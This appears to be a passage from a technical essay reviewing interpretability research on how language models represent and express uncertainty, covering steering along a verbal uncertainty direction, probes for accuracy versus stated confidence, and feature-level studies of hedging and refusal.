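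Average verbal uncertainty can rise smoothly with α even if the model switches abruptly from a firm answer to a refusal on every question. This would happen if the questions had different thresholds, because each increase in α would make the model switch on a few more of them. Distinguishing this from a gradual increase in hedging requires scores for individual questions at many strengths. The difference matters because readers benefit from a hedge that matches the degree of doubt, which an abrupt switch can't provide.

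### Why Qwen responds less

Qwen2.5 follows the same trend as the other two models but needs much stronger steering. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation in the method's last step. Qwen's activations are larger, so its two groups lie further apart, and dividing by the length of the difference discards that distance.

In the two-dimensional example, the group averages are 5 apart, so a push of α = 1 covers a fifth of the distance between them. If every activation were ten times as large, the averages would be 50 apart. The normalised direction would still be (0.6, 0.8), but the same push would cover only a fiftieth of the distance.

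The strengths that Ji and colleagues later chose fit this explanation. They capped α at 0.4 for Mistral, 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.0 for Qwen. Qwen does respond to stronger steering. Its rate of confident wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 37.9% without steering to 27.3% at a maximum strength of 1 and 18.6% at a maximum of 5.

The size of the activations may not fully explain why sensitivity to steering differs between models. Qwen also receives the push in 12 layers instead of 17, so less of it accumulates. The first version of the paper, from April 2025, lists explaining the difference as future work. A fairly simple check would be to measure α as a fraction of the distance between the two groups. If the normalisation were the only cause, the curves for the three models should then roughly coincide.

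### What the claim requires

Ji and colleagues state their result in strong terms. Verbal uncertainty, they write, is "governed by a single linear feature". For that to be true, four things have to hold:

1. Activations at the end of a question differ consistently between questions that the model will answer firmly and questions that it will answer doubtfully.
2. This difference represents hedging itself, and not something that usually accompanies it.
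3. Moving the activations along the difference changes how much the model hedges.
4. The model does not hedge by any other route.

The clusters and the agreement between datasets are evidence that a consistent difference exists. The causal test is evidence that moving along this difference, the VUF, is *sufficient* to make a model hedge more or less. It is harder to say whether the difference represents hedging itself, and I return to that below.

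The remaining claim is that the VUF is *necessary* for hedging, meaning that there is no other route to it. Subtracting the VUF reduces hedging, but this doesn't show necessity, because subtraction can also offset signals from other directions. Suppose that a model's tendency to hedge is the sum of two signals along different directions, and that on some question the VUF contributes 3 and the other direction contributes 2. Subtracting 5 along the VUF brings the total to 0, so the model answers firmly even though the other signal is intact. Erasing the VUF component instead would leave a total of 2, and the model would still hedge a little, which would reveal the second signal.

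Arditi and colleagues erased their refusal direction, but Ji and colleagues only added and subtracted fixed amounts of the VUF. A test of whether the VUF is necessary would hold its component at a constant value, such as the average for the certain group, in every layer and at every token, and count how many of the questions the model normally declines it still declines. The closest result so far is in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026), which studied another small model, Qwen3-4B. Suppressing 20 internal features, rather than a single direction, reduced the share of correct hedges on simple logic puzzles from 99% to 0%.

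Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, took another route and constructed uncertainty directions without using any answers. They started with lists of words that express doubt or certainty, sorted into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, they calculated which change in an intermediate layer would make the model more likely to produce it, using the model's average *Jacobian*, a matrix that describes how small changes in that layer affect the last one. Within each category, they averaged the directions for the doubt words and subtracted the average for the certainty words. They then made the four results perpendicular to one another. Pushing models along these directions can make their answers hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions.

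This does not by itself refute the idea of a single direction. A single direction can have a cosine of 0.5 with each of four perpendicular ones, since the squares of the four cosines then add up to 1, the maximum possible. Pushing along any of the four would then also push half as strongly along the single direction, and that could account for all of the effect. Ruling this out would require removing the VUF component from each of the four and checking whether they still caused hesitation.

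A preliminary experiment by Braun and colleagues makes a single direction for hedging look less likely, though. They compared activations for pairs of prompts that differed as little as possible, one of which created a particular kind of uncertainty without naming it. They then checked which words each resulting direction promoted. The direction for ambiguity promoted "ambiguous", the one for conflicting evidence promoted "controversial", and the one for missing information promoted "cannot" and "unable". The model seems to distinguish between reasons for doubt before it expresses them.

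Ji and colleagues used short factual questions, where the reason to hedge is usually not knowing the answer. The direction they found might therefore be specific to missing information, and hedging on vague or contested questions might follow a different one. This is speculation, but they do suggest studying underspecified questions and controversial topics next.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's general warning about steering vectors applies to the VUF even for a single kind of doubt. They call the limitation "representational, not functional". The VUF can work well as a tool without being the mechanism that normally makes the model hedge.

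### Does the judge confirm its own choices?

The same judge chose the questions used to find the VUF and scored the steered answers. If its scores tracked something other than verbal uncertainty, such as an apologetic tone or a mention of missing information, the method would find a direction for that trait instead. Steering would then produce more of the trait, and the judge would score the change as a rise in verbal uncertainty. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible in principle.

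In reply, they chose the two groups by the answers' similarity to stock phrases instead of by the judge's scores. The 50 phrases, such as "This is just an educated guess, but..." and "Frankly, I'm baffled", express a speaker's own uncertainty. They measured similarity using numerical summaries of meaning from an embedding model, NV-Embed-v2. Adding the new direction to Llama 3.1 8B again raised the judge's scores on TriviaQA, and subtracting it lowered them.

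This makes it unlikely that the VUF reflects a quirk of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, because an unrelated embedding model would have to share that quirk. Readers can also see in the transcripts that the answers about Manhattan became more hesitant.

The reply is weaker against a property that both scoring methods share, and refusal is an obvious candidate. The judge gives refusals the highest possible uncertainty, and most of the 50 phrases, such as "I simply don't know" and "Not a clue", could stand alone as refusals. Only a handful are worded to lead into an answer. Both methods would therefore pick out questions that the model refuses to answer, and a direction that mainly controlled refusal would pass this test.

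Ji and colleagues also tried a second list of phrases, about things that nobody knows, such as "This is still an open question". It gave a similar direction, but this may only be because refusals resemble both lists more than plain answers do, so both lists select many of the same questions.

### Hard questions or hedged answers?

A more serious objection is that the certain and uncertain groups contain different questions, and the uncertain ones are presumably harder. They probably involve more obscure people and places, and the model is less likely to know the answers. Any feature that differs between the groups on average will contribute to the difference in means. If the model represents question difficulty and hedging along separate directions, the VUF will be a mixture of the two.

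The causal test can't show whether the VUF represents hedging or the difficulty of the question, because both predict the same result. Adding a direction that represents difficulty might also make the model hedge, since hedging is a sensible response to a hard question. Subtracting the VUF would reduce hedging in either case, by suppressing the hedge itself or by making the model treat the question as easy.

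There is good evidence that this method can pick up difficulty. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same procedure on some of the same models, taking the difference in means at the last token of TriviaQA questions. But it divided the questions by whether the model answered correctly, and ignored the wording of the answers. A new question's position along the resulting direction predicted whether the model would get it right, both on TriviaQA and on other sets of factual questions, such as which country a city is in, but not on school mathematics problems.

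Some of the models sometimes replied "I don't know" without being told to, and these replies correlated strongly with a question's position along the same direction. So this direction tracks whether a model declines to answer, even though the researchers extracted it without looking at hedging. We should also expect a direction extracted from the wording of answers to track whether the model knows the answer.

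Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed as few as 160 questions to find a direction that robustly predicted correctness, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. They also trained simple classifiers on the text of the questions alone. Within TriviaQA, the best of these predicted correctness slightly better than the internal direction did. Hard and easy trivia questions therefore differ in topic or phrasing, and a direction computed from the difference in means between groups of different questions can pick up those differences too. On the other factual datasets, the text classifiers did worse than the internal direction, by 5 to 18 points of AUROC for cities and 10 to 22 for the birth years of notable people, so the internal direction must contain something more general than TriviaQA's topics.

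The controls in Ji and colleagues' paper deal with parts of this problem:

| Control | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors | Hedging comes from disturbing the model in general | Difficulty, which is not a random direction |
| Extraction with stock phrases | The VUF depends on one judge's quirks | Difficulty, because the groups still hold different questions |
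| VUFs from other datasets | The VUF reflects the topics or phrasing of one dataset | Difficulty, because every dataset has hard and easy questions |

None of them holds difficulty constant. The weak correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy seems to be evidence that the VUF isn't only a measure of difficulty. If wording follows the model's internal uncertainty that loosely, sorting questions by wording would be quite different from sorting them by difficulty. But consistent refusals lower that correlation, and they probably make up much of the uncertain group. For those refusals, we can infer little from the low correlation about whether the model found the question hard.

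A better control would match the two groups for accuracy, so that each had the same share of questions the model can answer. Comparing firm and hedged answers to the same question would be better still, because it removes any difference in difficulty between the groups.

A mixed direction may reduce confident errors as well as a pure one. The difference matters more if the goal is to change how an answer sounds without changing its content. If steering along the VUF also raises the model's estimate of how hard a question is, a strong push could stop it from giving a correct answer it would otherwise give. The Manhattan example at α = 1.4 fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a push that only makes the model more likely to decline, so we can't tell from the transcript which one happened.

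## How separate the direction is from the model's internal estimate of being right

If the VUF partly measures how hard a question is, it should overlap with whatever in the activations predicts a wrong answer. But research on the confidence a model states as a number, which is closely related to hedging, suggests that expressed confidence is separate from the model's internal estimate of being right. "Separate" can mean three things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

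- *Weakly correlated across questions.* The model does not reliably hedge more, or state lower numbers, when it is internally less sure. The correlations of 0.05–0.71 that Ji and colleagues found between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy are evidence of this kind.
- *Near-orthogonal.* The direction for expressed confidence has a cosine near zero with the direction that predicts accuracy. Miao and Ungar tested this for stated confidence.
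- *Independently movable.* Steering changes the expressed confidence but not the answer or the internal estimate. Any method that adjusts a model's wording to fit its internal uncertainty needs this to be at least roughly true.

Two behaviours can be weakly correlated and still move together under steering. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports on three 32-billion-parameter models that write long chains of reasoning and often reach the same answer several times before they stop. At each of these points, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The ratings were only weakly related to whether the model then stopped, with a rank correlation of 0.15 (the highest possible value was about 0.59, because few of these points were final ones). Yet steering along the direction for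 high ratings had a large effect on whether the model reconsidered. In Olmo 3, steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait" or similar by 36 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22.

A direction that separated stopping from continuing changed the probability of "Wait" about as much as the confidence direction did, but it had little effect on the ratings. In Olmo 3, opposite pushes along this direction moved the average rating by 1.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the confidence direction. So it may be possible to change the probability of "Wait" without much effect on the ratings, but not to change the ratings without affecting "Wait".

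### Two probes and three prompts

Miao and Ungar used three prompts:

- *Answer only.* The model solves a problem step by step, with no mention of confidence.
- *Rate only.* The model states, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it could solve the problem, without solving it.
- *Both.* The model first rates its confidence and then solves the problem.

They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. For the answer-only prompt, they trained a linear probe to predict each question's accuracy, measured as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. For the rate-only prompt, they trained a second linear probe to predict the number the model would state.

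In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which is not instruction-tuned, the accuracy probe's direction at layer 21 correlated with accuracy at 0.80. The averages for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart along this direction (Cohen's d). If both groups were bell-shaped and equally spread out, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91. On new questions, the probes predicted 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence, as measured by R². The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar describe the separation as consistent across three models and four datasets, though these figures come from Qwen alone.

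The higher R² for stated confidence is not very surprising. The rate-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the model writes the number next, and the activation at the prompt's last token must already contain much of what determines it. The direction might partly reflect a tendency to write large numbers. Accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on a solution that the model hasn't started.

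A probe that predicts accuracy well also doesn't show that the model uses an estimate of its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar's causal tests don't settle this, because the researchers steered stated confidence and not the accuracy direction. The probe may only be detecting the topic and type of problem. A comparison with classifiers that see only the question text, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues made, would help check this.

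### What a cosine near zero shows

Two random vectors in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional activation space have a typical cosine of about 0.017, so small cosines are the default here too. If we drew a random pair of directions for each of the model's 28 layers, all 28 cosines would be below 0.04 about 60% of the time. The two probes are therefore about as unrelated in direction as random vectors, though even orthogonal probes can make similar predictions.

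Suppose that activations have two coordinates. A confidence probe reads only the first, and an accuracy probe reads only the second.

| Question | Activation | Predicted confidence | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| C | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| D | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The probes' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. But their predictions have a correlation of 0.8, because questions with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one. The cosine doesn't reflect this tendency because it depends only on which coordinates the probes use.

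The difference in means gives different directions for the same four questions. The confidence direction is the average of C and D minus the average of A and B, which is (2, 1). The accuracy direction is the average of B and D minus the average of A and C, which is (1, 2). Their cosine is 0.8. Steering along this confidence direction would raise predicted accuracy half as much as predicted confidence, even though the probes are orthogonal.

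As well as training probes, Miao and Ungar calculated differences in means for confidence and accuracy, using the rate-only prompt for both. The cosine between the two resulting directions reached +0.26 at layer 21, which is modest but about 16 times the typical value for random vectors. Whether confidence and accuracy are "orthogonal" in this model therefore depends on the method, and perhaps on the prompts, since the two probes came from different prompts.

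### Comparing whole subspaces

The cosine between two probes could miss shared structure, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of directions. They compressed the activations to 200 dimensions and fitted a probe. Next, they removed its direction, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until they had ten directions for each quantity. Each set of ten spans a *subspace*. They then ran four tests.

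| Test | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal angles | How closely the two subspaces line up | Average of 76.0–79.6°, depending on the layer, against 79.1° for random subspaces |
| Canonical correlation | The strongest correlation across questions between a position in one subspace and a position in the other | At most 0.40, and 0.23–0.36 in most layers |
| Removal | How much of a probe's R² remains after deleting the other quantity's subspace | 96–99% for stated confidence, 72–96% for accuracy |
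| Variance decomposition | How well one quantity's subspace predicts the other quantity | R² of at most 0.056, usually below 0.03 |

The repeated fitting largely solves the problem in the two-coordinate example. After the first confidence probe had used the first coordinate, the second coordinate would still predict confidence because the two vary together, so the next probe would use it. Both subspaces would then cover the whole plane, and all four tests would show strong overlap, but in the real activations they show little.

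The most informative test was removing the ten confidence directions from the activations. Linear probes could then no longer predict the model's stated confidence (R² fell to about zero), but they kept 72–96% of their original R² for accuracy. Most of the accuracy signal the probes found is therefore not linearly related to the model's stated confidence.

Some overlap remains. In the layer where the drop was largest, deleting the confidence directions reduced the accuracy probe's R² by 28%, which is probably more than deleting ten random directions out of 200 would. The closest pair of directions from the two subspaces was 56.8° apart in layer 3, compared with about 65° typically for two random subspaces of this size. In later layers the angle was above 62°, which is close to chance.

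The ten accuracy directions used in these tests also evidently missed much of the accuracy information in the activations. The unique R² for accuracy in this analysis was only 0.17–0.28, compared with 0.55 for the main probe. The missed information could overlap more with stated confidence.

Even a complete separation could have more than one explanation. If a model's ratings hardly track its accuracy across questions, a linear readout of one will barely predict the other, wherever the model represents them. The subspace results may therefore mostly be another measure of how uninformative the ratings are. The model could have two separate mechanisms, or it could have a single assessment of difficulty that has little influence on the rating it writes.

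### Reasoning contamination

The directions for stated confidence and accuracy pointed partly opposite ways when the model had to solve the problem as well as rate its confidence. For both prompts that ask for a rating, Miao and Ungar calculated the difference in means between high and low stated confidence and between high and low accuracy. With the rate-only prompt, the cosine between these two directions was about zero in the early layers and later reached +0.26. With the joint prompt, it was negative in every layer and reached −0.63. They call this *reasoning contamination*. They hypothesize that hard problems produce strong effort-related activations, which the model treats as a sign of engagement instead of difficulty. This would make the model most overconfident on the problems that are hardest for it.

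The two cosines come from different layers, +0.26 from layer 21 and −0.63 from layer 15. The joint prompt gives negative cosines at every layer, so the sign still reverses between prompts at layer 21, but the gap within any one layer is presumably smaller than 0.89.

The proposed explanation doesn't fit the design very well. In the joint prompt, the model gives its rating before solving the problem, and the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning that could contaminate its confidence. The model may be preparing to solve the problem, but the prompts also end differently. The rate-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the final answer. A better comparison would end both prompts with "Confidence:" and mention in only one of them that the model will also have to solve the problem.

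A large negative cosine can also come from a single property that varies a lot among the problems, such as length. Suppose the differences in means for confidence and accuracy are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the first coordinate represents length. Their cosine is −0.8, but without that coordinate it would be +1. This could happen if longer problems were harder but received higher confidence ratings under the joint prompt. Matching the problems for length would test this.

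Miao and Ungar's steering results are more useful for deciding whether the two can change independently. When they steered stated confidence while the model was solving the problem, its accuracy fell, and it fell more when confidence changed more. So in that setting, steering did not change stated confidence independently of problem-solving, although strong steering can also lower accuracy just by disrupting the model. Their calibration method avoids this by steering the confidence rating in a separate run, which leaves the solution unchanged.

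### The same question under different instructions

The VUF compares different questions, so it may mix hedging with difficulty. Miao and Ungar designed their steering vector for stated confidence to avoid this. They gave the model each question with 11 versions of the rate-only prompt, most of which had an added note meant to raise or lower the rating. They kept the questions that received at least one rating above 75 and at least one below 25, and calculated

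s(q) = mean of h over high ratings of q − mean of h over low ratings of q

v = mean of s(q) over all these questions

Here h is the activation and q is the question. If each activation is roughly the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the rating, the question's part is the same in both averages and cancels, which removes the effects of the question's difficulty and topic.

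The two averages differ in prompt framing, although Miao and Ungar write that the subtraction also controls for it. One note includes the sentence "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" and an instruction to give most problems a confidence below 20. Another describes the model as "a capable mathematical problem solver". The version intended to produce the highest ratings has no note. The subtraction therefore isolates the effect of the notes, which could come from an instruction to sound cautious, the mention of a low number, or a longer prompt.

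Steering with the resulting vector changes the model's stated confidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, average stated confidence on a set of mathematics problems was 45.3 without steering. Steering one way lowered it to 18.2, and steering the other way raised it to 85.8. But a direction that represented "follow an instruction to sound confident" would have the same effect.

Both confounds are hard to avoid at the last token of the prompt. If the question and the prompt are identical, the activation there is identical too, because sampling begins only when the model starts to write. A contrast that holds both fixed would have to compare different answers to the same question at a later token, such as the one after the answer.

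### Evidence for shared machinery

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SCIURus* that models do not calculate internal uncertainty separately from answering the question. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the end of the question to predict what share of 32 sampled answers would be right. They then damaged parts of the model and checked whether the probe's output and the model's performance changed together.

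In *causal tracing*, they ran the model on a question normally and then again with the subject's name blanked out. They repeated the damaged run many times, each time restoring the original activations at one location. If the probe and the answer rely on the same locations, each restoration should bring both back by the same proportion. For example, if the damage reduces the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probe's output from 0.8 to 0.4, a restoration that brings the probability halfway back, to 0.5, should also bring the probe's output halfway back, to 0.6. In most cases, this proportional relationship explained over 60% of the variation in the probability of the right answer.

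They also disabled attention and feed-forward blocks one at a time. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, the blocks that mattered for accuracy matched those that mattered for the probe more closely than chance would predict. The match was weaker than in causal tracing, with a median R² of 0.33.

These tests probably exaggerate the overlap somewhat. Disabling an early or late block can damage the model's ability to write coherent text, as Teplica and colleagues acknowledge, and that would affect both measures for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. The probe also reads the last layer, where the activation already has to determine the first token of the answer. Even so, the two measures moved in opposite directions in some cases. For a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the "Google" token raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer,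 which was also "Google".

This is all compatible with Miao and Ungar's findings. Teplica and colleagues compared factual recall with a probe for internal uncertainty, and did not test how a model expresses that uncertainty in words or numbers. Two signals can also come from the same blocks but lie along different directions. A model might estimate its chance of being right as part of trying to recall the answer, but make little use of that estimate when it states its confidence.

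Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compare expressed and internal confidence more directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four options and recorded its activations just before it chose one. Linear probes on these activations predicted the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence, with an R² of 0.58. They also predicted, with an R² of 0.39, a verbal confidence rating that the model gave in a separate run after seeing its own answer.

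The two predictions overlapped only partly. For the verbal rating, the activations added 0.27 to the R² beyond what the token probability explained, which leaves about 0.12 for the token probability alone. For the token probability, the activations added 0.45 beyond what the verbal rating explained, which leaves about 0.13 for the verbal rating alone. These figures match the correlation of 0.3–0.4 that Kumaran and colleagues report between the two measures in the four models they tested. They conclude that both measures are incomplete readouts of a single, richer internal representation.

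Being able to predict both signals from the same activation doesn't establish that they share a single representation or a common source, because an activation has thousands of numbers and can contain two unrelated signals. But the result does make it unlikely that the model works out its verbal confidence only when asked for a rating. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports this with steering experiments, which found a confidence signal at the token just after the answer. A model's attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so the signal there couldn't depend on the rating request that came later. The answers were typically a few tokens long and had no hedges, so the signal wasn't simply a record of hedging.

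The activations that predicted both of these measures in Gemma 3 were poor at predicting correctness (AUROC 0.59), and so was the token probability (0.62). "The model's internal estimate of being right" can therefore refer to different things. Miao and Ungar's probe predicts how often the model gets a question right, while the token probability reflects how strongly it favours one option. Stated confidence may match one much better than the other.

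*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* shows this difference by comparing directions in activations from just after the answer. In Gemma 3, the difference-in-means directions for verbal confidence and token probability had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 32. In Gemma 4 31B, the similarity was 0.35–0.48 across layers 31–40, which is still far from orthogonal. But in Gemma 4, a probe for correctness and a probe for whether the model would later stand by its answer were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

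In Gemma 3, the two confidence directions were nearly parallel even though the two measures were only loosely correlated across questions, which is a good reason not to infer the angle between two directions from the correlation between their measures. This mismatch is possible because a difference in means keeps only what separates the extreme cases on average and ignores everything else that affects each measure. Two directions can also work separately even when their cosine is substantial. In Gemma 4, the part of the verbal-confidence direction perpendicular to the token-probability direction still changed how often the model withheld its answer.

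The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests why measures of uncertainty can disagree even if they start from the same state. It orders the measures by where in the computation researchers take them: the outputs of individual components, the residual stream, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. Each step can lose information. In an example based on a small Qwen model, the sampled responses to a mathematics question agree on a wrong answer, so the entropy over meanings is low, but the activation lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

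### How researchers ask for confidence

The choice of prompt can change which measure of confidence looks better. Kim and Kang tested five models on four datasets in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when calculating its token probability.

Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Its AUROC rose to 0.757 when the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability. This changed which measure scored higher in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only changes too large to be noise. Most of the shift came from the instruction, since a prompt that asked for a short guess without mentioning confidence made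 the two measures nearly equal.

A mismatch between a model's stated and internal confidence can therefore come partly from a difference in prompts. This could affect Miao and Ungar's cosine of less than 0.04, which compares an accuracy probe from the answer-only prompt with a confidence probe from the rate-only prompt. Their subspace tests are less vulnerable to this problem because they used matched activations for both quantities.

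It also matters whether the model gives its rating before or after it answers. Miao and Ungar had the model rate its chance of solving a problem it hadn't attempted, while Kumaran and colleagues had it judge an answer it could see. For Gemma 4, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that a correctness probe was close to chance at the end of the question (AUROC 0.53) but reached about 0.66 after the answer. Because the VUF is extracted before the answer, it may miss uncertainty that arises only once the model has chosen its answer.

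However, seeing an answer may not help a model judge it much. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the ratings barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones, and tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given.

Changing the rating scale seems to matter less. Cheng and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 9, from 1 to 100, and as "low", "medium" or "high", and found that their direction was robust across these scales. This makes it less likely that the direction merely represents large numbers, at least in their models. Their directions from five datasets also had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 with one another.

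Most of these results concern confidence stated as a number rather than expressed through hedges, so they leave open how separate the VUF is from the model's estimate of being right. To test this directly, researchers could extract the VUF and train an accuracy probe on the same activations. They could then steer along the VUF and check whether the probe's output changes in later layers and whether the model still gives the same answer.

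## Hedges, refusals and confidence scores: one signal or several

A model can express doubt by hedging, declining to answer, or giving a low confidence score when asked. If all three depend on the same internal state, correcting that state should improve all of them, and findings about stated confidence should largely apply to the VUF. If they depend on different states, a model that has learned to hedge well might still report 95% confidence in its guesses.

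The simplest test is to get several of these outputs from a model for the same question and check whether they agree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) did this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using factual and mathematical questions and five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model for a confidence number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between numbers and that choice.

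Under these rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that acted on its own ratings would answer every question it rated 90 or higher. The models passed on 26.8% of those questions.

But 87% of the ratings were that high, and a measure that hardly varies will rarely correlate strongly with anything. The low correlations show that these numbers are nearly uninformative, not that they come from a separate internal state. Larger models do somewhat better. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models rated the same answers with a label and with a number. The rank correlation between the two was 0.36–0.51 in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, which is still low for two ratings of the same answer. To find out whether the outputs share a cause, researchers have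 to change something inside the model and see which outputs change.

### One puzzle, three formats

Mazzaccara and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, using puzzles in which the right amount of doubt is clear. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil *is* in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil *might* be there. There were 150 puzzles of the first kind and 300 of the second. Because the two versions of a puzzle differ by a single premise, this design avoids much of the problem with the VUF, whose certain and uncertain groups contain different questions.

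The model responded in three formats. In the first, it completed a sentence such as "The stamp ...", choosing between words like "is" and "might". In the second, the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the information didn't settle the question. In the third, it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as certain.

The model handled the settled puzzles well in every format. On the open puzzles, it was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a confidence score.

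These percentages are not fully comparable. The 14% leaves out 61 responses in which the model listed all the boxes or repeated the clues. The model also scores its confidence in the answer to a yes/no question without first giving an answer. A 5 could therefore express certainty that the pencil *might* be in the blue box, which would be correct. This ambiguity may explain some, but probably not all, of the gap between scores and words.

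### Certainty as the default

To look for the cause, Mazzaccara and colleagues used *transcoder features*. These are the components of a second network trained to imitate a model's feed-forward blocks, and only a few of the many components are active at a time. The researchers searched layers 20 to 29 for features that were more active in one version of the puzzles and also pushed the next word towards "is" or "might".

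The features specific to settled puzzles contributed almost nothing to the word "is", which came mostly from features active in both versions. The features specific to open puzzles supplied most of the push towards "might", and the strongest 15 accounted for half of it. The researchers conclude that certainty is the model's default and that uncertainty is a *sparse override*, a small group of features that must be active enough to displace the default.

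When researchers suppressed the model's top 20 uncertainty features, its correct hedges gradually disappeared. With the features at three-quarters strength, 69% of the hedges remained, falling to 39% at half strength, 16% at a quarter and none at zero. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features or random features had no effect at any strength. When the model was wrongly certain about an open puzzle, its uncertainty features were active but weak, making up 17% of the total activation, compared with 30% when it hedged correctly.

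On this account, the model writes overconfidently when its signal for doubt is too weak, without any separate mechanism for overconfidence. The VUF suggests instead that certainty and uncertainty are two ends of a line, so steering should work equally well in either direction.

The evidence for the override is stronger than the evidence for the default. Removing 20 features shows that certainty doesn't depend on those 20, but a dedicated mechanism for certainty spread over 200 features would also survive their removal.

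### Twenty features and one direction

Mazzaccara and colleagues then raised the same 20 uncertainty features to three times their normal activation on the puzzles where the model had been wrongly certain.

| Format | Wrongly certain | Fixed by the boost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words ("is" or "might") | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The first row is the least surprising, because the researchers chose the features for pushing towards "might" and "could". The second is more informative. The researchers did not use the phrase "I don't know" to select the features, so hedging and declining must share at least part of their cause. This fits Ji and colleagues' experiment, in which steering along the VUF turned a firm answer about Manhattan's rivers first into a hedged one and then into a refusal.

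The scores barely changed. Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this to saturation: in these cases the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 95%, so modest steering could not change the outcome. The scores may also depend on other parts of the model, since *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence scores in other small models to a compact set of components in the middle and late layers.

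Another possible explanation is that the uncertainty features are mostly inactive when the prompt asks for a score. The boost multiplies a feature's activation, so a feature at zero stays at zero. Tripling their activations would then do little, even if the features could affect the score when active. A better test would set them to the levels they reach when the model hedges.

The researchers did use fixed levels of this kind on another task, with everyday questions such as whether someone could start a fire using kindling. The answers became less certain, more so for improbable events than for probable ones. The researchers write that this "confirms the linear dimension of uncertainty expression" that Ji and colleagues found.

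It confirms part of it. A small set of internal features does control how much doubt the model puts into words, on more than one task. But each feature writes its own vector into the residual stream, so tripling the features adds

2 · (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₂₀d₂₀)

where a is a feature's activation on the current question and d is the vector it writes. The activations vary between questions, so the direction of the push does too. With just two features that write (1, 0) and (0, 1), a question with activations of 3 and 1 gets the push (6, 2), and one with activations of 1 and 3 gets (2, 6). The cosine between these pushes is 0.6. Steering along the VUF adds the same vector every time.

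The two descriptions would be equivalent if nearly all the pushes for different questions pointed in the same direction. The study did not check this, which would require extracting the VUF from Qwen3-4B and comparing it with the pushes. Without that comparison, the results support a small set of features for refusals and doubt expressed in words at least as well as they support a single direction. They do not support a direction that controls expressed confidence in every format.

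This evidence also comes from one small model with its reasoning mode turned off. The researchers boosted the features only on puzzles they already knew the model had got wrong, so the fixes don't show how often the same boost would make it doubt a settled conclusion.

### A rating stored after the answer

Experiments on how models produce confidence ratings give another reason to expect these ratings to differ from hedging. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* studies this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The model reads a prompt with a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and finally "Confidence:". It might compute the rating at that final colon by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might use *cached retrieval*, evaluating the answer right after reading it, storing the result in the activations at the line break, and fetching it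 later.

To tell these apart, the researchers took a direction that separates high from low ratings and added it at one token at a time.

- At the line break, steering changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25.
- At the final colon it also worked, but later, in layers 30–35.
- At the token immediately after the line break, it had no effect.
- At the token just before the answer, it had no effect either, although that token's activation determines the first word of the answer.

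This order is what cached retrieval predicts, and the lack of hedges in the answers rules out a mere record of their wording.

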